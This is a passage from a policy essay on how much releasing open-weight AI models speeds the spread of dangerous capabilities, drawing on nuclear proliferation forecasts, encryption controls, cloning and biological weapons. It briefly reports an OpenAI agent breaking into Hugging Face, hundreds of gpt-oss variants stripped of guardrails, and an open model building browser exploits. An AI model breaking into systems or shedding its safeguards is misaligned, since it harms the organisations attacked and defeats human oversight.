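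Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. The first matters less when comparing two open models, because tuning inflates both scores. High scores also don't guarantee that a model is useful. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work.

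The lag also changes over time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that it might grow from between three and six months to about nine months, as Chinese developers lost access to rented chips and American companies made their models harder to distil. Even without such changes, the lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

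### What download counts can show

Download figures measure how widely people use a model, not the effect of releasing it. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b would overstate that effect if most of the people downloading it would otherwise have used a Qwen model.

Some figures suggest that users do switch easily. The Centre for Future Generations found in July 2025 that five of the ten most downloaded text models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Customers of a service built for switching are likely to switch more than most, so that figure probably exaggerates how easily a bank would change models.

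Counts of modified versions have the same weakness. The hundreds of gpt-oss variants without guardrails show that people wanted an unguarded model and had the skill to make one. Without gpt-oss, they would probably have altered another open model, if a comparable one existed.

### A worked example

Kimi K2.5 is a convenient case because Epoch AI has scored it, at 148.2, and rivals have had time to match it. Moonshot published its weights on 27 January 2026. The first closed model to score that highly was GPT-5, with 150.0, nearly six months earlier on 7 August 2025. The next open model from another developer to pass 148.2 was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, with 149.9, on 7 April 2026. By this estimate, Moonshot could have delayed open models of this capability by ten weeks if it had kept the weights private.

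Even ten weeks may overestimate the delay. Z.ai had published GLM-5 on 11 February, and its score of 146.6 was lower by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Treating the two models as equal gives a delay of 15 days.

Nobody has measured when an outsider could have trained such a model alone, so the fourth date rests on assumptions:

- The index score stands for the capability that matters.
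- Nobody has already published an open model close to this level.
- The final training run takes 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5.
- The outsider rents H100 chips for $2.50 an hour each and runs them at 40 per cent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- Failed experiments, data and staff bring the total to ten times the cost of the final run.
- Nobody steals the weights or distils a hosted model.

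The final run then costs

5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600) × $2.50 ≈ $10 million

and the whole project about $100 million. If costs fall by a factor of between 3 and 16 a year, the range used earlier for falling training costs, a group with $1 million would have to wait between 1.7 and 4.2 years. A group with $10 million would wait between ten months and 2.1 years. For a state the obstacle would be chips, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

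The second assumption was false in January 2026, and it affects the answer more than any of the others. DeepSeek had published V3.2, which scored 146.5, on 1 December. If every developer had stopped publishing in January, a group could have spent its million dollars improving V3.2, and the wait for something like Kimi K2.5 would have been far shorter than 1.7 years. The long delays are realistic only for capabilities well beyond anything already public.

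Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that people who have open weights can use a model but can't improve on it as a frontier company would. They can adapt an old model to new tasks, but a large advance depends on someone releasing a new one.

### One developer or all of them

The delay depends on how many developers hold back. Under the same assumptions, the wait for a model at Kimi K2.5's level would have been as follows.

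| Who keeps weights private | What ends the wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai alone | Kimi K2.5 is already public | None |
| Moonshot alone | GLM-5.1, 7 April | 10 weeks |
| Moonshot and Z.ai | Probably DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 24 April | 12 weeks |
| Every developer | A group with $1 million trains its own | 1.7 to 4.2 years |

The third row is less certain because Epoch AI gives V4-Pro no score. The row relies on AISI's finding that V4-Pro did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.5, a closed model that scores 149.9 on Epoch's index.

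Let t₁ be the date when the first developer publishes a capability, t₂ the date when a second one does, and T the date when an outsider could train its own. If only the first developer had held back, public access would have been delayed by t₂ − t₁. If only a later developer had held back, there would have been no delay, since the capability was already public. The effects of the individual decisions therefore add up to only t₂ − t₁, or ten weeks in the example. If none of the developers had published, the delay would have been T − t₁, which is years, even though each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

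The same is true of a delay. If Moonshot alone had waited six months before publishing Kimi K2.5, people would have had GLM-5.1 after ten weeks. If all developers had waited six months, the public would have received the capability six months later.

Some single releases matter. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In mid-October 2026 it was still the best open model at hacking, even though Kimi K3, a strong general model, had been public for more than two months. Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of the models they released in November, so another open model as good at hacking may take a while to appear. Z.ai's delay for safety work, described by Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, therefore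 probably kept some hacking ability from attackers for a time.

At the other extreme, Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, about four weeks after Moonshot published the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Ergo is unusually good at something dangerous, its release added almost nothing to what attackers could already download.

### "Someone else would have released it"

Developers who use this excuse are sometimes right, and their claim can be checked. They should be able to name the other developer, give a likely date, and show that its model has the dangerous ability as well as a similar general score. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks.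 Those benchmarks didn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been a substitute for Opus 4 in that respect, and its scores alone didn't show that keeping Opus 4 closed was pointless.

A substitute model may also depend on the first release. Developers learn from one another's published models, so Z.ai might have needed longer to build GLM-5.1 if its competitors had kept theirs private. But a gap in the market gives the next developer more reason to publish. Simply comparing release dates leaves out both effects.

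Suppose the excuse passes every check. Imagine ten guards who each leave a different door of a warehouse unlocked. Each can truthfully say that the burglar would otherwise have used another door. The burglar still got in because the doors were unlocked, and the owner would be wrong to conclude that locks don't work. She would need all ten guards to lock up, since persuading only one would not help.

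The excuse that someone else would release a similar model anyway is therefore a good reason why a developer shouldn't have to hold back alone, but a poor reason to oppose a rule that binds its competitors too, because they would also have to hold back.

The rule would have to cover more than one country. If all American developers had withheld their weights in 2026, anybody could still have downloaded Kimi K3 in July. If all Chinese developers had withheld theirs, the delay would have been about four months at most, because Amazon published Ergo, an American open model that passed Kimi K3, on 1 December. Ergo may have been partly a response to Chinese competition, in which case the delay would have been longer.

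Competition law also restricts companies from agreeing among themselves to hold models back. The Manhattan Institute reports that American laboratories have asked Congress for legal protection so that they can cooperate on security, including against distillation. It proposes granting this protection to companies that promise to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks. The proposal is meant to get more American open models released, but it would also replace separate release decisions with a shared test, which anyone who wanted fewer dangerous releases would need too.

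### What defenders and researchers lose

A developer who withholds weights keeps them from hospitals, security firms and universities too. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face asked closed models to help it respond, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a version of Z.ai's open GLM instead, as @IT recounts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

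The objection is serious, but the counterfactual applies to defenders too. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K2.5 private, a security firm would have waited the same ten weeks as a criminal. If a rule had bound all developers, both might have waited years. Nobody can consistently argue that withholding a model doesn't affect attackers, because they will use another one, but leaves defenders helpless.

Defenders have one advantage, since hosted models are several months ahead of open ones and a law-abiding firm can ask for access. Criminals can open accounts too, but hosts can ban them. Withholding weights therefore hurts defenders less than attackers, as long as hosts let defenders do their work, which they failed to do for Hugging Face. A host could fix this by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic did when it gave selected partners early access to Mythos. Small organisations and those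 in poorer countries would probably be approved last, and an open model may be the only one they can use.

How quickly attackers and defenders can act also matters. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an example from October, when its researchers gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and repaired the flaw, but more than 200 million people were still exposed because they were waiting for the update. Defenders could use the same model to find flaws before anyone else does, but they would still need to deliver the repairs faster.

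AISI points out that some safety research requires a model's weights, including its own staff's work on how models function internally. But much of that research can use models that are already public, and a developer can give selected researchers a newer model's weights under tighter security than Meta used for LLaMA.

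## Comparing the claim with past forecasts of nuclear proliferation

Any forecast of how fast a dangerous capability will spread depends partly on guesses about what other people will decide to do. Governments and scholars have made such forecasts about nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and enough of them are now public to check how often the pessimists were right and where they went wrong.

### Kennedy's warning and the estimates behind it

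On 21 March 1963, when only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful", there might be "10 nuclear powers instead of 4", and "by 1975, 15 or 20". He also imagined a president in the 1970s facing "a world in which 15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

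Kennedy was counting all nuclear powers, including the four that already existed, so ten by 1970 meant six new ones, but Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reports him as predicting 15 to 25 "new" nuclear states. His forecast was also conditional, since "unless we are successful" referred to the test ban he was arguing for. In May he was gloomier, and NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Gloomy On Test Ban* quotes him as saying that without an agreement soon "the genie is out of the bottle". That summer the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Because his condition was only partly met, it would be unfair to judge his warning as an unconditional prediction.

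The figures came from a memorandum that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had written to Kennedy that February. McNamara forecast eight more nuclear states: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He also predicted that the cost of making weapons would fall by a factor of two to five. According to Yusuf, he rated various countries' motivation to get a bomb as high for China, moderate to high for Israel, moderate for West Germany, and low or unclear for most of the others. Kennedy did not mention these ratings at the press conference.

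In June the American intelligence agencies produced their own estimate, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). The CIA released a fuller version in 2026, with some passages about Israel still deleted. The estimate also lists eight countries, but with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. All eight had the money and skill to build weapons within ten years, but the analysts believed that only China had started and that Israel probably would. They wrote that "only time and self-imposed restraints" stood in the way of the other six.

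The analysts also estimated how long each country would need to test a device once it decided to. Their estimates were one or two years for Canada, two or three for Israel and Sweden, four or five for West Germany and India, and five or six for Italy and Japan. Canada never built a bomb despite having the shortest estimate, and neither did Sweden, West Germany, Italy or Japan. Israel, India and China did.

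### What Yusuf found

Yusuf's survey covers forecasts from the start of the nuclear age to about 2008. He used declassified American documents and writing in English, including work by British, Canadian, French, German, Indian and Australian experts, but no Soviet or Chinese forecasts. Most classified American estimates made after the Cold War are still secret, so he relied on independent experts for those years. The older record also has gaps, because the CIA usually withheld the names of the countries it suspected. When the agency released three old estimates with the names left in, the National Security Archive (2005), a research group that obtains government papers, treated it as a novelty.

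The forecasts were much too pessimistic overall, and independent experts were more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. Hardly any forecasters explained their method. The National Planning Association, an American research body, was an exception. In 1960 it used measures of industry and technology to conclude that twelve countries could make plutonium weapons within five years.

The table compares some of the best-known forecasts with what happened. Yusuf is the source for the 1966 and 1975 forecasts and for McNamara's.

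| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight more states might have the bomb within a decade | Two of the eight by 1973, China and Israel. India and South Africa followed |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | Without a test ban, 10 powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 | Six in 1970 and seven in 1975 |
| CIA, June 1963 | Eight more states able, one already trying, another likely to | Three of the eight built weapons |
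| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | As many as 32 powers by 1995 | About eight in 1995 |
| CIA, 1975 | Ten more states had the potential and the incentives | Two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa |

The 1970 count includes Israel, which built its first bomb in secret, and the 1975 count includes India, which called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion.

Yusuf argues that early forecasters erred mainly because they looked at technical ability and paid too little attention to intent. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, claimed that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. As late as 2020, The New York Times' *Can 50 Years of Minimizing Nuclear Proliferation Continue?* said much the same about the world of 1963. But according to the CIA, Canada had long had nearly everything it needed to make atomic weapons and had chosen not to.

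Not all forecasters made this mistake. McNamara considered motives in his ratings, and the CIA's analysts wrote that political and military considerations would probably matter more than wealth or skill. The public heard how many countries could build nuclear weapons, but not why most of them might never try.

Yusuf also found that every state that acquired the bomb had earlier appeared on someone's list of suspects. This is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the lists were long. He counts at least 19 states that were leading suspects at some point, and most of the states on the lists never began a weapons programme. The CIA's 1975 list of ten states did not include North Korea, which tested a device in 2006.

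Pessimism about proliferation rose after shocks. In 1966 the American agencies thought that only India could build a bomb in the next several years. India's 1974 test proved them right, and a year later the CIA named ten more candidates. China's 1964 test had a similar effect on outside experts. Beaton was relatively optimistic in 1962, but in 1966 he forecast 32 nuclear powers. Pessimism also rose after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear equipment was exposed in 2003.

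### Errors in the other direction

Some states moved faster than the forecasters expected. In 1946 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, and repeated it in a report circulated five days before the Soviet test of August 1949.

China also surprised the analysts. In 1957 they didn't expect a Chinese test for at least ten years, but it came after seven. The 1963 estimate correctly gave late 1964 or beyond as the likelier date, but the analysts were wrong about the bomb's material. They had photographed what they took to be a small reactor and assumed that China would use plutonium from it. China instead used highly enriched uranium, which the CIA had not expected it to have before 1966 at the earliest.

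The Americans underestimated the Soviet Union and China, which had already decided to build a bomb, and overestimated countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which were able to build one but hadn't decided to. India was between the two groups. Analysts expected it to test around 1967, but its first test came in 1974. It tested again in 1998, when almost nobody expected it to, and openly declared itself a nuclear power.

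It therefore matters a great deal to forecasters whether a government has committed itself to building nuclear weapons. Americans who routinely discounted alarming forecasts would have been wrong in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

### Nine states, and the programmes that ended

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia (which inherited the Soviet arsenal), Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. According to Asterisk, South Africa dismantled its six warheads, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine traded away the Soviet weapons on their soil for economic and security assistance. Iraq, Syria and Libya had illicit programmes that never produced a bomb. Argentina and Brazil moved away from the option of building nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and in 1994 they confirmed that they would keep to a regional treaty banning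 them.

Kennedy's figure of 25 nuclear states was the top of a range in a warning, and most of the countries on such lists had no programme to stop. Subtracting today's nine from 25 therefore overstates how many nuclear states the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) prevented. The Free Beacon made the opposite mistake when it measured the treaty against a world with no further spread. A better test is why countries that seriously considered a bomb changed their minds.

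### Why so few

Six explanations compete, and each would teach something different about AI.

A country that trusts a nuclear ally's security guarantee has less need of its own bomb. Asterisk describes these guarantees as a trade, in which countries gave up their nuclear ambitions in return for protection by NATO or the Soviet Union. In 1963 the CIA expected West German interest in a bomb to rise if Germans came to doubt that America would use nuclear weapons to defend them. But Britain and France kept their own weapons while belonging to NATO, and neutral Sweden still abstained. If guarantees were the main reason countries abstained, anyone who wants countries to forgo a dangerous technology needs to offer them something in exchange.

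The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970, so it cannot explain why six of the CIA's eight candidates were still doing only peaceful research in 1963. Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out, as did several states with weapons programmes. But after India's 1974 test, exporting countries agreed on which nuclear goods required inspections, and by 1975 the treaty had 91 members, up from 46. The CIA had predicted in 1963 that even an agreement without China would inhibit other countries that refused to sign and strengthen domestic opponents of the bomb. If that is right, a rule can be worth having even when important parties refuse to join.

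Rivals agreed on such rules, though with difficulty. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes an informal pause in Soviet and American testing that lasted nearly three years before Moscow resumed tests in 1961. Uncertainty over how to verify compliance was one of the problems in the accompanying talks. By March 1963 the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of inspection, and the two sides were arguing over whether to have three inspections or seven.

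The CIA estimated that a minimal nuclear weapons programme, yielding one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140 to $180 million up to the first test. A programme making 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600 to $700 million, and France had already spent $2.5 billion. The expense probably discouraged some European governments, but China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all paid for weapons despite being poorer than Sweden or Canada. If cost had been the main barrier, the lesson for AI would be discouraging, because the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by at least a factor of three every year, while McNamara worried about nuclear weapons becoming two to five times cheaper.

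The CIA thought that deep-rooted reluctance would keep Japan from starting a nuclear weapons programme within the decade, and that public opinion would help keep Canada from starting one. It also thought India was unlikely to authorise a weapon while Jawaharlal Nehru was prime minister. Nehru died in 1964, and India tested a nuclear device ten years later. Such attitudes can restrain a government, but some depend on one leader or on a fresh memory such as Hiroshima, and no AI disaster has yet left a comparable memory.

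**Coercion.** In 1963 the CIA expected Israel to develop nuclear weapons "unless deterred by outside pressure", and the pressure that followed didn't stop it. Pakistan and North Korea also built them despite foreign opposition. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor. Such a strike needs a building to hit, so it might work against a large AI data centre but not against a model file stored on thousands of computers.

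The forecasts may have over-predicted proliferation because most of the countries on the lists never wanted a bomb, and controls had little to prevent. If so, the record is not evidence of how well controls work, but it is a reason to distrust anyone who assumes that actors will do something because they could.

Over-prediction probably explains most of the gap between Kennedy's figures and the outcome, since so few of the suspected countries ever began a programme. It explains less well the cases of South Africa, which had built weapons, and Sweden, whose government repeatedly said it was about to decide and then postponed the decision. Guarantees and the treaty may also be why some countries never wanted a bomb, so their effect can't be fully separated from over-prediction. The warnings themselves may also have spurred governments to act, which would complicate the explanation further.

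Walt Rostow, an official in the Johnson administration, had a sensible answer to this variety. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (1964), he argued that Washington should find out what drove each country's decision and work on that directly. The US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation judged that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread, but doubted that other countries would abstain indefinitely if the superpowers kept racing each other. Most other countries did abstain, although the superpowers raced for another two decades.

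### How far the comparison carries over to AI

People who reject the comparison usually start by pointing out that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make. Yusuf gives the standard international figures of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium per warhead. A country that gives away enough for one bomb has that much less, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights still has them.

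Nuclear material was less scarce and less visible than this contrast suggests. By 1963 natural uranium had become much easier to buy, and more than a hundred reactors, most of them small, were running or under construction in countries without the bomb. The CIA admitted that the early stages of a plutonium programme looked almost exactly like peaceful research. A control on chips can have gaps and still match what nuclear inspectors had to work with.

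India's reactor at Trombay is a closer parallel to chips than uranium is. Canada helped build it, and the United States supplied its heavy water on condition that inspectors could check how the water was used. The CIA pointed out that India was building up its own supply of heavy water and could be free of these controls in about two years. A restriction on chips also lasts only until the buyer can make a good substitute, which is why Huawei's output matters. India took another eleven years to test, so the end of the restriction didn't lead straight to a bomb.

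Restraint by most countries was enough to keep nuclear weapons rare, but restraint by most AI developers does little to keep a capability rare once one of them publishes a model's weights. Suppose eight states can build a bomb and each has a 90 per cent chance of abstaining, whatever the others do. On average they will produce 0.8 new nuclear powers, and the rest will still have no bomb. Now suppose eight developers can each build a dangerous model, and each has the same 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights private. The chance that all eight do so is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent, and a single publication gives the model to everyone who can run it.

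The nuclear forecasts were also mainly about governments. After the Cold War, according to Yusuf, analysts came to assume that terrorists would eventually carry out a nuclear attack. None has happened, but a terrorist would first have to obtain the material and then build a working weapon. Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can skip the first step. The nuclear record is therefore more useful for judging whether a rival state will race to the frontier than for judging whether criminals will use a model that is already public.

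Finally, states that chose not to build a bomb usually had some alternative. Allies had American or Soviet protection, and members of the NPT were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. AI has so many ordinary uses that few governments would agree to go without it, but they might not need to own the most dangerous models if they could trust a supplier to give them reliable access to hosted ones. After the June 2026 shutdown, some European lawmakers wanted their own models, much as the CIA had expected West Germans to want their own bomb if they lost faith in American protection.

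## Comparing the claim with other technologies said to be unstoppable

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) records that in 2023 William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told US senators that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle". Kennedy had used the same image for nuclear weapons sixty years earlier. But a bomb requires rare material, while an AI model is a file that can be copied, so the history of nuclear weapons can't settle whether Dally was right. Other technologies are closer comparisons, and some were just as easy to copy.

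### The idea that everything possible gets built

The best-known form of the general claim is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless research and development effectively cease, people will eventually gain every important basic ability that some possible technology could give them. He argues that even if nobody funds a line of research, better instruments and general knowledge will eventually make it so easy that a tiny effort completes it. He says the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people try, or if people could develop it but never do.

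The conjecture is weaker support than it seems for the claim that AI controls cannot work. It gives no date, so a control that delays a capability for ten years is consistent with it. It also doesn't imply that everyone will have a capability once somebody does, and Bostrom adds that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and they claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea at once. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. In 1886, Charles Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium.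 They accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a very useful technology, but not to forgo it.

The usual reply to claims that a technology is unstoppable is that technology is path-dependent, meaning what people build next depends on what they happened to build before. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Simultaneous inventions also show only that some ideas were ripe, and nobody can list the ripe ideas that no one took up.

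Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a position between the two that I find more convincing. He thinks policy can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. Order can matter as much as the final outcome. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, imagines a world where people had vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas their great epidemics. Similarly, delaying a dangerous AI capability by a few years is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

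### Encryption, where the pessimists were right

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government tried to limit it by restricting exports and by promoting a device called the Clipper chip. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats these as separate disputes.

American export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. In practice, companies could easily export only software with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. The same search for a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long, far longer than the age of the universe.

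The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls well, but two federal agencies would each hold half of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen. Its use was voluntary, but documents obtained by the campaign group EPIC show that the FBI believed this type of encryption had to be mandatory.

People predicted early on that export controls on encryption would fail. In a 1993 manifesto for the "cypherpunks", a group of programmers who wanted strong encryption for everybody, Eric Hughes wrote that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely dispersed system. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, had already spread abroad. Officials also struggled to define what they were controlling. In 1994 they ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that the same programs on a diskette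 needed a licence.

Both policies ended much as the cypherpunks expected. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's encryption while defeating the government's access to it, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, urged the government to encourage the wide use of cryptography. *NRC Cryptography Report*, which Gilmore (1996) posted to the cypherpunks' mailing list, recommended that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". In January 2000 the government let companies sell consumer products with encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review.

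The prediction was right, but its technical reason was only part of the explanation. Sandberg blames the controls' failure on the ease of copying code and the growth of trade on the internet. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues instead that the plan for government-held keys ended because industry made the case that it would hold back American technology companies around the world. Duo, a security company's news site, mentions both the flaw in Clipper and strong opposition from technical experts and civil-liberties groups. Nobody could have kept PGP from a determined user, but the government also gave up limits it could still enforce against companies.

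Those limits had some effect while they lasted. Barnett and colleagues write that the controls collapsed within five years, which is about right for Clipper, but the export rules were older and outlived it. Under those rules, companies such as Netscape sold foreigners a weaker version of their products, so for years many ordinary users abroad had encryption that a well-equipped government could break. The hypothetical senator who says you can't ban mathematics is right about code that people have already published, but he would be wrong to conclude that rules on large companies do nothing.

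### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, the only lamb born from 277 embryos. Several people soon predicted a cloned child. In 2001 the fertility specialists Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos announced that they would produce one, and in December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, claimed to have done so but never offered proof. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, nobody has verified the birth of a human clone.

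Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, but Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded because very few people wanted to clone humans. Barnett and colleagues accept cloning as a counterexample to their theory, and explain it by the many decades cloning would take to give anyone a competitive advantage. Both explanations seem right to me. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and few parents would accept a success rate as low as the one that produced Dolly the sheep. Technical difficulty became a weaker explanation in 2018, when Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys.

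Editing the genes of embryos is a harder case, because it could one day prevent inherited diseases and more people might want it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Rules and professional norms did not stop him, but nobody reported another such birth outside his experiment for at least the next six years.

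Sandberg's explanation, which applies well beyond biology, is that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers want funding and prestige and companies fear lawsuits, while criminals are already breaking the law. A rule that cannot prevent the first violation may therefore still keep an industry from forming. That was enough for gene editing, since one edited child does not let strangers make more, but it would not be enough for a dangerous AI model, which can spread from a single release.

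### Biological weapons and the Soviet violation

In the 1960s the United States had a large biological weapons programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that by perfecting such weapons America would show poorer countries how to get a cheap means of mass killing. President Richard Nixon gave up the programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975 with no inspectors.

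The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. This is a better precedent than the Treaty of Versailles for those who fear that Beijing would sign an AI treaty and cheat. The violation lasted almost two decades, and other governments suspected it but couldn't prove it.

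The convention may still have been useful. The wide spread of cheap biological weapons that Meselson feared has not happened, and Sandberg credits a strong taboo and general political agreement, though he thinks the risk may be growing. The difficulty of making such weapons may be as important a reason. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. If AI removes that difficulty, the taboo will have to restrain people who care about it much less than governments do.

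Governments adopted an international ban on blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them on a battlefield. The International Committee of the Red Cross said at the time that their production and spread had "appeared imminent". Sandberg finds that governments have since largely supported the ban and shown little interest in the weapons, though some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors, which may partly get around the ban.

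### Maas's catalogue of restraint

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has listed about 160 possible cases of technological restraint. He gives subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to AI, and says many of the cases need much more analysis.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a very mixed set of examples of technologies that were abandoned or neglected. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned weapons that would have scattered radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network that might have become a Soviet internet. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

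The motives for restraint were also mixed. Some governments thought a technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. Others stopped because of infighting or political instability. Maas finds only a few cases where fear of the risks, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure seems to have been decisive. He still concludes that states held back more often than one would expect if they simply followed their interests, and more often than people at the time expected.

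Maas warns against applying this directly to AI. Past restraint was easier when a project needed a long series of steps with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution owned the whole project, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022, he judged these features absent or weaker for AI. The public has become more hostile to AI since, to judge by the local measures against data centres that American voters passed in November 2026. But developers now earn tens of billions of dollars a year from AI, so there is even less hope than in 2022 that a lack of profit along the way will make restraint easier.

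### Whether people only give up useless things

Barnett and colleagues reply to such lists that governments can give up a technology when it has a good substitute or little value. Nuclear power is easy to restrict because coal and gas also produce electricity. They say the real test is a technology that gives its owner a quick and overwhelming advantage, and that efforts to prevent such technologies fail.

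The objection succeeds against several of Maas's cases, including cloning. A bomb that could destroy a continent had little use. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to drivers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time seem more likely to have been the main reason.

The objection that abandoned technologies were not useful fails if its supporters judge usefulness by whether anyone built the technology. Drago calls the argument unfalsifiable because it treats anything people abandoned as unimportant. A fairer test is what informed people thought before the decision. By that test, biological weapons were not useless, since the Soviet Union spent heavily on them after America stopped. American and Chinese manufacturers had developed lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes before the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons. America still showed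 restraint in giving up biological weapons, although it had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

Drago adds that governments can help create a substitute. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete with coal, and years of subsidies helped make them competitive.

AI is useful, so the world is unlikely to abandon it as it abandoned cloning. Most proposed controls, however, cover particular abilities. Very few people want help making a virus, but a model that can provide it can also help write software, which millions of people want. Banning the first ability may therefore mean withholding the second. Removing biological knowledge from the training data is an attempt to separate the two.

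### What the historical record leaves out

People rarely remember a weapon that nobody built, but they remember a failed ban because the banned thing is all around them. Maas thinks this makes people underestimate how often restraint has worked.

A small calculation shows how large the error could be. Let p be the true share of dangerous technologies that people held back, a the chance that historians record such a case, and b the chance that they record a failure. The share of restraint in the record is then

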